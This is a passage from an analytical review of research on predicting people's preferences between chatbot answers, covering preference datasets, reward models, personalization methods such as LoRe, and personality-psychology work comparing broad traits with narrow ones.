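| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on circumstances | 12% | +1 point | 0.1 points |

Refusals illustrate how the last column is calculated. A change of 31 points means that the response that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%. Someone who predicts that the refusal will lose in the 16% of pairs where this feature applies, and guesses in the other 84%, is right 0.16 × 65.5% + 0.84 × 50% = 52.5% of the time. For any feature, the gain over guessing is half the change in win rate multiplied by the share of pairs where the feature applies. Even a strong preference therefore adds little accuracy if it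 rarely applies, which is one reason that predicting choices takes several features.

Answers that depend on circumstances are nearly as common as answers that emphasize sustainability, so a count of how often features occur would rank the two about equally. But knowing that an answer depends on circumstances barely helps predict whether an unknown person will choose it. The average effect could be small because some people strongly like such answers and others strongly dislike them, as with emoji in the invented dataset.

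A feature that predicts choices may not be desirable to train on. The strongest effect on Chatbot Arena involved refusals. In many of the pairs with a refusal, one response declined a toxic request and the other complied, and people mostly voted for the one that complied.

### How the choice of data affects sufficiency

Features can be sufficient only for the differences that a dataset contains. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with diverse values, and its features concern content, such as practical steps or social justice. Movva and colleagues call these differences *measurable preferences*, and they call the ones that also predict people's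 choices *expressed preferences*.

The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. That is reasonable for a study of taste, but it removes the questions on which a few stylistic features would probably predict choices worst. The 67% figure therefore doesn't cover everything people ask chatbots.

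The way pairs were selected also made prediction easier, since close comparisons are harder to predict. For PRISM, the pairs used for prediction were the highest- and lowest-ranked of four responses. For Reddit, the winning comment needed at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the loser. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, accuracy was 88.8% on the quarter of comparisons where the model was most confident, compared with 72.8% overall. Accuracies from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Comparing a small model with a full one is safer because both are tested on the same pairs.

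The weights may not transfer to new data even if the features do. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Annotators' apparent aversion to sustainability on Community Alignment is probably an artefact, since three quarters of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model could use the feature to predict choices in this dataset and then wrongly penalize a good answer about solar panels.

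The researchers tested whether the features resemble people's reasons by using explanations that annotators in Community Alignment had written for their own choices. They had a language model judge whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the four features active in that comparison. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. If a third of explanations would match by chance, the active features correspond to a genuine reason in about 41% of cases, (60.4 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3). That is a fair result for features learned without seeing any explanations, and the test uses the choosers' own words, which the survey behind the 21 categories did not. But the result also means that many reasons are missing from the active features or that people describe them differently.

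### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a large study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe its method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom choose a topic and write to two unnamed chatbots at once, for at least three turns. They then pick the better chatbot, or declare a tie, on task performance, communication style, conversation flow, trust and safety, and overall quality. Prolific's post *The State of HUMAINE*, which uses data collected through June 2026, covers 50,769 votes with a winner.

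Prolific's researchers tried to predict the overall winner from the conversation. They measured qualities such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, added quality scores from a language model, and reached about 66% accuracy. Further tuning changed this by less than half a percentage point. Embeddings alone reached about 59%, which the researchers attribute to embeddings capturing a conversation's subject better than its quality. A language model that read both responses side by side changed accuracy by about a point.

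They also showed a language model some choices, asked it to explain them, and turned its explanations into features such as "cites named sources". When they had the features scored again without revealing the choice, prediction became 1.4 points worse. The researchers conclude that the explanations were rationalizations. The 21 categories may have the same problem, because GPT-4o knew which answer had won when it wrote its reasons.

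However, reasons from a language model sometimes pass this test. The features in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from a language model that had seen the choices, and they predicted new participants' choices with accuracy well above the 55% achieved by always picking the more popular type of answer. The result may differ partly because that study used only clear preferences and its strongest features were headings and length, which a program can count.

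Prolific leaves open whether 66% is the limit of what is predictable. The remaining 34% could be inconsistency or information that the models failed to use, and the company plans a study with repeated comparisons to find out. There are two other reasons to doubt that 66% is a general limit. First, HUMAINE deliberately pairs models whose contest is hardest to call, because those votes are the most useful for ranking, so its votes are harder to predict than votes on random pairs would be. Second, the attempts described in the post do not include a reward model fine-tuned on the votes, which was the strongest predictor in every dataset that Movva and colleagues tested.

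### Does 65% of the variance explain 66% accuracy?

Prolific also argues for the limit using a factor analysis of the five ratings. One factor explains 65% of their variance, so people seem to form one overall impression that influences every rating. The post argues that a predictor can at best recover this impression, so the factor's share of the variance limits accuracy. It adds that the match between 65% and 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

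The two percentages are on different scales. Suppose that the predicted lead of one response over the other and the lead the person actually felt are jointly normal with means of 0, and correlate at r. The prediction then picks the right winner whenever the two have the same sign, which happens with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A predictor that explains 65% of the variance has r = √0.65, or about 0.81, and an accuracy of about 80%. An accuracy of 66% requires an r of only about 0.48, or about 23% of the variance. The formula is approximate because real ratings have only three possible values, but rounding to three values is unlikely to reduce 80% to 66%. A predictor that fully recovered the shared impression should therefore be considerably more than 66% accurate.

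The percentages also measure different relationships. The 65% comes from correlations among one person's ratings and doesn't involve the content of the conversation. If each person gave the same answer to all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but the overall winner would be no easier to predict from the text. If the five ratings were unrelated, the first principal component would still explain 20% of the variance, whereas random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Removing one of the five questions would probably change the 65% but not the 66% accuracy.

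The match is therefore most likely a coincidence. The factor analysis is still useful evidence that the five ratings do not measure five separate things. The trust and safety rating adds little in most comparisons, since Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of trust and safety ratings were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

### Richer embeddings and cyclic preferences

When the full model is a reward model, it can't represent cyclic preferences because it gives each response a single score. Dong and colleagues call the resulting loss the *agreement cost*, and the loss from merging responses that people distinguish the *embedding loss*. They prove a theorem about how the two change as an embedding becomes richer.

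Their example has three responses and two yes-or-no features, say headings and examples. Response 1 has only headings, response 2 has only examples, and response 3 has both. Two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent, if a third of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 3, 1, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2.

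A reward model whose only input is headings has to give responses 1 and 3 the same reward, so it predicts 50% between them. Its best prediction for response 2 against either one is also 50%, because response 2 loses to response 1 two thirds of the time and beats response 3 equally often. Compared with a predictor that uses the true probabilities, the model loses 0.082 bits per comparison, all of it embedding loss.

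A reward model given both features can distinguish all three responses, so its embedding loss is 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, predicting a probability of two thirds requires one reward to exceed the other by log 2. Response 1's reward would therefore have to exceed response 2's by log 2, response 2's exceed response 3's by the same amount, and response 3's exceed response 1's. These differences add up to 3 log 2, but differences in reward around a cycle always add up to 0. The best the model can do is give all three responses the same reward, which again predicts 50% for every pair and loses 0.082 bits, all of which is now agreement cost.

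The theorem gives a lower bound on the total avoidable loss, using natural logarithms:

avoidable loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

Here e is the average squared error in the win probabilities caused by merging responses. P is the share of response triplets that form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least a chosen margin δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a nearly unanimous comparison. ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the difference in reward that corresponds to a majority exceeding 50% by exactly δ. Dong and colleagues show that as an embedding adds detail, e never increases and a lower bound on P never decreases.

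These results do not show that richer embeddings increase the total loss. In the example, both models have a true loss of 0.038 when averaged as in the theorem, over random draws that sometimes pair a response with itself. The bound is nearly exact for the coarse embedding, which uses only headings (0.037), but much too low for the rich one, which uses both features (0.012).

Adding detail to an embedding can't worsen the best possible fit, because a reward model could give the same rewards as before without using the extra detail. If the total loss rises, as it often did in the experiments on jokes and sushi, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards, or an embedding that lost some old detail while adding new. The theorem's bound covers only rewards whose predictions stay within a range set by the pooled preferences. Limited data could also raise the loss in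 practice, since extra detail gives a model more opportunities to fit noise.

Both reward models in the example are right 50% of the time. A model that compares two responses directly, without scoring each one, could be right two thirds of the time, and every time if it were also given which of the three groups the person belonged to. The language model that compared HUMAINE's responses side by side didn't have to score each one separately, yet it changed accuracy by only about a point. This is evidence that cycles are not the main obstacle there, but it is weak, because the model's predictions might not have reflected a cycle even if one existed.

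## Predicting behaviour from broad traits or narrow ones

Personality psychologists compared small models with fuller ones long before anyone did so for chatbot answers. Their small model predicts a person's behaviour from scores on a few broad traits, and the full model predicts it from the person's answers to every item on the same questionnaire. The broad scores are sums of those answers, so the full model has all the information in the small one and more. Psychologists disagree about whether the extra information improves the predictions.

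### Domains, facets and nuances

Psychologists call the broadest traits, such as the Big Five, *domains*, and divide each domain into narrower traits called *facets*. The Big Five Inventory–2, a 60-item questionnaire, has three facets per domain and four items per facet, so a domain score combines 12 answers. *Nuances* are narrower than facets, and researchers usually measure them with single items.

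In *The finer details?*, Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022) use the trust facet as an example. Its items cover whether someone finds fault with others, has a forgiving nature, is suspicious of others' intentions, and assumes the best about people. The first three probably measure separate nuances, and the fourth is probably the reverse of the third. Two people can therefore have the same trust score when one holds grudges and the other is suspicious of others' intentions.

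Psychologists have not yet agreed on a list of nuances. *Nuanced HEXACO* is a meta-analysis of how stable and heritable nuances are and how well different raters agree on them. It argues that if hundreds of nuances are valid traits, personality has far more dimensions than psychologists thought, but it still describes the broad traits as useful summaries.

### Tests on held-out people

Paunonen and Ashton (2001), in *Big five factors and facets and the prediction of behavior*, compared the Big Five with their facets as predictors of 40 behaviours. The facets predicted behaviour noticeably better, even when the researchers used no more facets than factors. Paunonen (1998), in *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior*, had already found that adding narrow traits to the factors generally improved predictions much more than adding the factors to the narrow traits.

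Extra predictors always improve the fit to the data used to set their weights, even if they are random numbers. In an ordinary regression on n people, p random predictors explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in an outcome. With 200 people, five random predictors would explain about 2.5% and fifty would explain about 25%. *Incremental criterion prediction of personality facets over factors* recommends a statistical correction for this. A more direct remedy is to set the weights using data from some people and test the predictions on others, as four later studies did.

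Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, analysed data from 8,719 members of a British study of people born in one week of March 1958. They used the participants' answers to 50 personality items, given at about age 50, to predict 40 outcomes, such as income, voting and body mass index (BMI), most of them measured about five years later. They set the weights on three quarters of the people, using a method that shrinks weights towards zero to limit overfitting, and predicted the outcomes of the rest. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

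*Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (Mõttus, Bates and colleagues) used a similar method with a 240-item questionnaire and ten outcomes, including education, BMI, smoking and exercise. Stewart and colleagues predicted 53 self-reported outcomes among American adults, from forgiveness to heart disease. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* (Gutiérrez, Aluja and colleagues, 2026) compared five questionnaires among psychiatric outpatients and volunteers from the general population in Spain. Its 11 outcomes included income and number of close friends.

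The last three columns of the table show what share of the variance in an outcome each model predicted, on average, in held-out people. The figures for Gutiérrez and colleagues are averages over their questionnaires.

| Study | People | Items | Domains | Facets | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus | 8,719 | 50 | 4.2% | – | 5.5% |
| Mõttus and colleagues | 3,561 | 240 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
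| Stewart and colleagues | 6,126 | 60 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | about 3,100 | 60–290 | 6% | 9% | 11% |

Single items predicted best on average in every study. They outperformed domains by about 30% on a 50-item questionnaire and about 150% on a 240-item one, probably because a longer questionnaire covers more nuances. The percentages in the first two rows are all small, and even 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between predicted and actual outcomes. Stewart and colleagues' percentages are higher partly because many of their outcomes, such as forgiveness, are close to being personality traits themselves.

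The method does not seem to favour items. When Seeboth and Mõttus simulated data in which five underlying traits produced every link between items and outcomes, the domain scores predicted better than the items 83% of the time. In the real data, the items predicted better for 37 of the 40 outcomes.

The 2026 results are less certain. Items outperformed domains on all five questionnaires, but Gutiérrez and colleagues report that every 95% interval for a difference between levels included zero. Those intervals probably reflect how much the difference varied between small test portions of the data, which makes them a conservative test of the average difference. But the five comparisons share outcomes and many participants, so they are not independent confirmations.

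In the same study, the 290 items of the longest questionnaire explained 39% of the variance in the people used for fitting but only 13% in others, which shows why predictions should be tested on held-out people. *Personality’s voice*, a 2026 study of how people talk while solving problems in teams, reports that domains explained 12% to 19% of the variance and facets 11% to 30%. Those figures measure fit to the study's own data, so the higher maximum for facets is weak evidence that they would predict better in new teams.

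### What a domain score leaves out

An answer to a single item reflects what the item shares with the rest of its domain, what is specific to the item, and error. Mõttus and colleagues report that answers to the same item given a week or two apart correlate at about 0.65, which suggests that about 35% of the variance is error. They also cite Robert McCrae's estimate that two thirds of an item's error-free variance is unique to it. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of the variance in a typical answer comes from the domain and facet, and about 43% is stable but specific to the item.

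Adding up answers emphasizes what they share, because the parts specific to each item and the errors mostly cancel. This loses useful information if an outcome depends on one of the specific parts. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items about sociability and every pair of items correlates at 0.5. The first principal component is the sum of the ten answers, and it explains 55% of their variance. The other nine explain 5% each, and one of them can be the difference between the answer to "I love big parties" and the average of the other nine answers.

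Now suppose that weekly drinking correlates at 0.1 with the sum, at 0.3 with this difference, and at 0 with the other eight components. The components are uncorrelated, so the shares of drinking they predict add up:

0.1² + 0.3² = 1% + 9% = 10%

The sociability score predicts 1% of the variance in drinking, and all ten items together predict 10%. A component with 5% of the variance in the answers therefore accounts for 90% of the variance in drinking that the items can predict. A researcher would see this by correlating each item with drinking separately, since the correlation is about 0.28 for the party item and 0.05 for each of the others.

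Items within a facet can also cancel each other out. Stewart and colleagues found that people high in identity foreclosure (settling on an identity without exploring alternatives) tended to agree that they are full of energy but also that they rarely feel excited or eager. These two items count in opposite directions in the same facet, so the facet score hides both associations.

The amount of variance lost does not reliably indicate how much predictive power is lost. Gutiérrez and colleagues calculated an effective number of dimensions, a measure like effective rank but based on eigenvalues. On average, domains kept only 6.7% of the items' effective dimensions but a little over half of their predictive power. Domains explained 6% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 11% for items. Much of what was lost by summing items was error or unrelated to these outcomes.

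### Does the item-specific part do the predicting?

Items could predict outcomes better than domain scores because of their specific content or because a regression can weight the shared content more flexibly. Seeboth and Mõttus tested this by recomputing the domain scores without the five items that best predicted each outcome. The 45 remaining items still measured the same five domains, but the scores lost about 19% of their predictive power. Removing five random items reduced it by only about 1%. Some of the domains' predictive power therefore came from particular items that happened to be included.

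The result of another test is harder to interpret. The researchers removed from each item the part that domain scores could predict, then used the remainders to predict outcomes. The remainders explained 5.1% of the variance, compared with 5.5% for the complete items. When Stewart and colleagues did the same with facets, the share of variance explained stayed at 18.0%. Both teams take such results as a sign that much of the predictive information lies outside the Big Five.

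However, the procedure does not remove the domain from the items as a set. To avoid comparing an item with itself, the researchers left it out of the domain score when calculating its remainder. Take a domain with just two items, which have equal variances and correlate at 0.5. The remainders are

item 1 − 0.5 × item 2 and item 2 − 0.5 × item 1

and their sum is 0.5 × (item 1 + item 2), which is the domain score at half its size. A regression on the remainders can recover the domain whenever it helps. The same generally holds with more items and more domains, although shrinking the weights makes the recovery less complete. The results could have looked much the same if the domains had done all the predicting.

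This also affects Stewart and colleagues' check for a halo effect. They subtracted from each item the score predicted by the sum of all the others, and the domains still explained 16.5% of the variance, compared with 16.6% before. The five adjusted scores together still contain nearly all the information in the original five, so the check reveals little about how much of the prediction came from people rating themselves as generally good or bad.

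Gutiérrez and colleagues do not mention leaving items out when they subtracted the next broader level. They found a much larger drop, from 11% of the variance in outcomes explained by the complete items to about 4% explained by the remainders. The 4% figure is probably a better estimate of what item-specific content can predict by itself.

### The case for broad traits

Single answers are unreliable, and one argument for broad traits is that adding up a dozen answers reduces the error. But unreliability also lowers accuracy in tests on held-out people, so the items would have predicted worse than broad traits there if error had outweighed their specific content. The final prediction is also a weighted sum of many answers, which cancels some of the error. When Mõttus and colleagues averaged people's answers with ratings by someone who knew them, the share explained by items rose from 9.4%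 to 10.5%, while the share explained by domains barely changed.

Domains also need fewer weights. Cross-validation, which means testing on held-out data, shows that this advantage was not decisive with thousands of participants. That result may not apply to a company with data on 200 employees, where 50 weights would be hard to estimate and five domain scores might well predict better.

Cross-validation on random splits also does not test transfer to a new outcome, population or questionnaire, because the held-out people took the same survey and the researchers predicted the same outcome for them. Item weights have to be learned again for each outcome, and similar outcomes can need very different weights. In the Estonian data, the items associated with frequent drinking were almost the opposite of those associated with drinking large amounts. People who drank small amounts frequently tended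 to be inhibited, while those who drank less often but in large amounts tended to be sociable.

Stewart and colleagues measured how well a prediction made for one outcome worked for the others, on a scale where 1 means it worked as well for them as for its own outcome. In one of their two surveys, the average was 0.45 for predictions from domains and 0.31 for predictions from items. They count the lower figure as a strength, which it is for distinguishing the risk of heart disease from the risk of divorce, but it is a weakness for predicting an outcome that nobody has measured yet.

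Cross-validation does not guard against items that merely restate the outcome, because the overlap will also be there in new people. One of Stewart and colleagues' personality items describes someone as temperamental and easily emotional, and one of their outcomes includes a statement about moods that change without good reason. In the Estonian questionnaire, two items about overeating contributed heavily to predictions of BMI. When Mõttus and colleagues dropped them, the variance explained fell from 14.1% to 8.1%. The remaining items still explained as much variance as the facets did with the overeating items included.

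Restatement can't explain the whole advantage of items, though. None of the 50 items in the British study mentions voting, income, smoking or the number of cars a person owns, but items predicted all of these better than domains did, except how many cigarettes smokers had per day.

The remaining argument for broad traits is that they can explain an outcome as well as predict it. Conscientious people tend to live longer, and conscientiousness might affect many habits that no questionnaire lists, such as following medical advice. Seeboth and Mõttus reply that this generalization is risky if only a few specific habits matter, and that a habit is probably easier to change than a broad trait. But an item that predicts an outcome doesn't necessarily cause it. Educated Estonians were more likely to enjoy mental challenges, which could be a result of their education. Predictive accuracy in held-out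 people can't show whether the causes are broad traits or narrow ones.

### Enough for which outcome?

Five dimensions can be nearly sufficient for predicting one outcome but far from sufficient for another. The table gives examples from Seeboth and Mõttus, showing the predictive power of the domains as a share of that of the items.

| Outcome | Domains | Items | Domains' share |
|---|---|---|---|
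| Sleeping enough | 14.5% | 15.8% | 92% |
| Job satisfaction | 2.8% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Income | 7.6% | 11.5% | 66% |
| Education | 13.6% | 21.2% | 64% |
| Voting in the last election | 1.6% | 3.2% | 50% |

For high blood pressure the domains matched the items, but only because both predicted less than 1% of the variance.

Narrow traits have not been shown to add more to the prediction of specific behaviours than to that of broad outcomes, such as education. Seeboth and Mõttus had 19 people rate how broad each outcome was, and Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11 raters. Neither study found a meaningful relationship between an outcome's breadth and the advantage of narrow traits, so it is hard to tell in advance when five broad trait scores will be enough. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which found age differences in people's values at several levels of detail, recommends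 choosing the level that suits the question or, if possible, reporting several.

The shares in the table would probably be lower with a longer questionnaire, because 50 items cover few nuances. In the Estonian study, 240 items predicted 26.6% of the variance in education, and the domains predicted less than a third as much. The samples and questionnaires differ, but the five domains look much closer to sufficient compared with 50 items than with 240.

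## Whether differences between people fit a few dimensions

A personality questionnaire measures each person on dozens of items, but a chatbot company may have only a few choices from each user. *Low-rank personalization* therefore assumes that each person's reward function is a mixture of the same few reward functions. This assumption has worked well on simulated users. For real users, the results of two studies from late 2026 conflict on the more basic question of whether people's tastes differ enough for their past choices to improve predictions at all.

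### Mixtures of shared rewards

Bose and colleagues call their method LoRe. It has K *basis rewards*, R₁ to R_K, which all users share, and each user has K weights:

user's reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

In the LoRe experiments, each basis reward is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of an embedding from a pretrained reward model. With K = 8 basis rewards, LoRe learns 32,768 parameters from all users' choices together and only 8 weights for each user. Training fits the basis and the user weights jointly, using the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only the 8 weights.

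The people in the invented dataset fit this description with K = 2. Everyone gives clarity a weight of 3, while half give emoji a weight of +1 and half −1. One basis reward can be 3 × clarity + emoji and the other 3 × clarity − emoji, and each person puts all their weight on the one that matches their taste in emoji. K is not the number of ways in which people differ. These people differ in only one way, but they need two basis rewards because the basis also has to contain their shared taste for clarity.

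### Why the sign of the weights matters

LoRe requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. With one basis reward (K = 1), every user's weight must be 1, so everyone gets the same reward. Even without the sum constraint, a positive weight would only rescale the basis reward R₁, and users would still agree on which response is better in every comparison. If R₁ rewards emoji, for example, the model cannot represent a user who dislikes them.

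A second basis reward equal to −R₁ solves the problem. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8R₁ − 0.2R₁ = 0.6R₁, and swapping them gives −0.6R₁. Shenfeld and colleagues instead let weights be negative, so one basis reward can represent both tastes. In general, K + 1 of LoRe's basis rewards can represent the same tastes as K basis rewards whose weights can be negative, much as the three corners of a large enough triangle can enclose any set of points on a two-dimensional sheet of paper. LoRe's restriction requires only one extra basis reward, but that matters when the dispute is over whether K should be 1 or 2.

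Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with 60 simulated users who liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. With one basis reward, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, close to guessing. Also with one basis reward, their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two basis rewards, LoRe reached 88.8%.

The simulation also shows that K can understate how varied a population is. The simulated users' tastes involved ten qualities, yet a single basis reward with free signs gave 89% accuracy, and accuracy stopped rising by K = 4. The ten qualities overlap, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tastes, but probably more than one.

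### How accuracy changes with the number of basis rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues varied K, the number of basis rewards, on PRISM while giving the model 40 choices per user. Predictions improved until K reached about six, and only slightly after that. The singular values of the table of users and choices levelled off at about the same point, so the researchers suggest using them to choose K.

However, the choices in this test came from language models playing PRISM's participants, with about 50 judgments per prompt. Models were used because the method needs many people to judge the same responses, and in PRISM different people judged different ones. Six may therefore be the number of ways a language model varies its answers when it imitates different people.

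*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' real choices. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns shared starting weights that it can quickly adapt to a new user. Using two basis rewards instead of one helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so the paper used two.

This is weak evidence that people differ in only one or two ways, because personalization of any kind added little. Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of choices on PRISM, against 64.4% for a single reward model fitted to everyone. It reached 64.5% without a feature that makes training concentrate on hard-to-predict users. The method also adapts to each user in a single step from shared starting weights, so users' rewards may stay close together whatever K is.

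### Three explanations for a small K

People may mostly agree, in which case one shared reward predicts their choices nearly as well as any model could. They may disagree along only a few directions, as low-rank personalization assumes. Or they may differ in many ways that a few choices per user are not enough to reveal.

The cost of estimating an extra weight shows why the shortage of choices matters. If a researcher fits a user's weights to n choices without any penalty, each weight adds roughly

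0.72/n bits

to the log loss on new choices, because its estimated value is slightly wrong. The approximation is good only when n is large. With 4 choices it gives 0.18 bits per weight, and with 225 choices 0.003 bits. Suppose that knowing someone's exact taste in emoji would save 0.1 bits per prediction. Estimating it would make predictions worse with 4 choices and better with 225. Penalizing large weights lowers the cost, but it also hides part of the real difference.

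PRISM is at the low end of this range. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per user after setting some aside for testing. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports an average of 5.7 conversations per user and argues that estimating each user's weights separately from so little data is unreliable.

The three explanations predict different results as the number of choices per user grows.

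| Explanation | Do personal weights improve predictions? | Best K as choices accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly agree | No | Stays at 1 |
| They differ along a few directions | Yes | Levels off at a small number |
| There are too few choices per user | Only with more choices | Keeps rising |

A small K from one dataset with a few choices per person is compatible with all three.

### LoRe's published accuracies

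Bose and colleagues originally reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model, and was just as accurate for new users. These results seemed to rule out the idea that people mostly agree, and the gain would be remarkable with fewer than four examples per user.

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code released with the paper. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the reward model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas, which a model could use to pick the winner. When they formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They add that, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the bug affected the published accuracies. It's unclear by how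 much, since 98% is far above the published 71%.

Cai and colleagues had already rerun LoRe on two of the same datasets. In the Reddit data, 40 annotators chose between summaries of posts, and the researchers trained on 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 annotators.

| Dataset | Results from | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% |
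| Reddit, 100 per annotator | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit, 100 per annotator | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Reddit, 150 per annotator | Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Reddit, 150 per annotator | Cai and colleagues | 68.1% | 68.6% |

In the new runs, LoRe's gain over the single reward model on PRISM became a small loss, and its gains on Reddit shrank to half a point. The Reddit gains shrank because the single reward model did much better than before, not because LoRe did worse.

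LoRe's other success was on simulated users, where it reached 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for a single reward model. Bose and colleagues created those users by mixing ten existing reward models, using nonnegative weights that added up to 1. The simulated users therefore met LoRe's assumptions exactly, so the test could not show whether real people do.

### Removing the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, directly measures how much the differences between people contribute to accuracy. It penalizes each user's deviation from the population's weights separately. After fitting, the researchers can set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy drops.

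The main test used 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. Users chose among four answers at a time, and one choice can produce three pairs, so 225 pairs may represent only about 75 choices. That is still far more per user than PRISM has. The researchers tried K from 1 to 20 and held out whole conversation turns for testing.

At every K, the method predicted held-out choices about 3.0 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.0%. Removing every personal deviation lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. The whole improvement therefore came from fitting the shared part of the reward to this dataset's choices, not from personalization.

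LoRe scored 3.2 points below the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, which suggests that its weights had memorized the training data.

Personal deviations still did not help when the researchers repeated the fit with a range of penalties on them, including no penalty. They ran this check because tuning had picked the strongest of the five penalties tried, which kept each user's reward very similar to the shared one and could have caused the null result. The deviations also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

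Adapting to new users made predictions slightly worse. The researchers learned the basis from 140 users and then fitted only the deviations of the other 60. The shared reward alone predicted 66.6% of these new users' choices. Adding a deviation fitted to 5 pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and adding one fitted to 50 pairs lowered it to 66.1%.

Another check split 941 users into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The first half's reward predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own reward. But a shared reward fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on another dataset, Community Alignment, fewer than the pretrained model did.

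These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people differ along a few directions that are easy to find in the embedding. If they did, eight basis rewards and 225 pairs per user should have produced some gain. The results fit better with people agreeing with one another, or with the embedding not containing their differences.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method can detect differences between users on simulated data where they knew the answer. The 60 simulated users judged a common pool of responses, and on 37% of the pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. In one run, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community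 Alignment, a user's own reward was about as accurate as another user's.

The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM itself. They picked a direction in the embedding space and removed any preference along it. They divided users into two groups and shifted the embeddings so that one group preferred responses further along the direction and the other preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it. The method can therefore find opposite tastes even with as little data as PRISM has.

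However, even the weakest planted preference tested was very strong. Its shift was half the length of a typical difference between two embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would account for about 1/64 of the length, so the planted shift was about 32 times as large. The simulated users were also unusually easy to tell apart, because they chose without randomness and never judged pairs they were nearly indifferent about. Even so, the method matched only about half of them to their own tastes. Testing a series of weaker planted preferences would show how small a difference the method can detect.

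Eldagla and colleagues interpret their null result as a limit on what their method can recover from the available data with the embedding they chose, not as evidence that people lack individual preferences. Weaker tastes, or tastes that the embedding encodes differently, could still exist. They tested only two datasets and one pretrained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Training that model to rank responses in a single order might have weakened the features people disagree about.

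### Large differences in taste on Arena

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about personalization. It fits a model of choice to 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The model assumes that people's reward for a response depends on its accuracy as scored by a language model, 13 features of style and tone, and which chatbot wrote it. Each taste has an average and a standard deviation across users, and also shifts with three scores that summarize the prompt.

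The table gives some of the estimates in units of reward, where a response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time. The tastes for length and bold text are for an increase of one standard deviation. The last column is a rough calculation of how much variance each taste adds to one response's lead over the other, assuming the two responses' features are independent.

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Share of responses | Variance added to the lead |
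|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | −0.06 | 1.5 | 4% | 0.17 |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.19 |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 6% | 0.07 |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | – | 0.14 |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | – | 0.18 |

The standard deviation across users is larger than the average taste for 10 of the 13 features, and for 8 of those the estimate is at least twice its standard error. Length is an exception because nearly everyone prefers longer answers. Assuming tastes follow a normal distribution, the model implies that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables. Users disagree about links five times as strongly as about length, but links are so rare that the two tastes add about the same variance.

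Fradkin and colleagues then simulated *routers*, programs that choose which of ten chatbots' answers to show. The baseline always showed the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten on average. A router that picked the best answer for the average user won 54% of the time against this baseline. A router that also had each user's exact tastes won 65%. When the router had to estimate those tastes from 40 simulated choices, it won 60%. If it also had to choose a chatbot before seeing any answers, it won only 54%.

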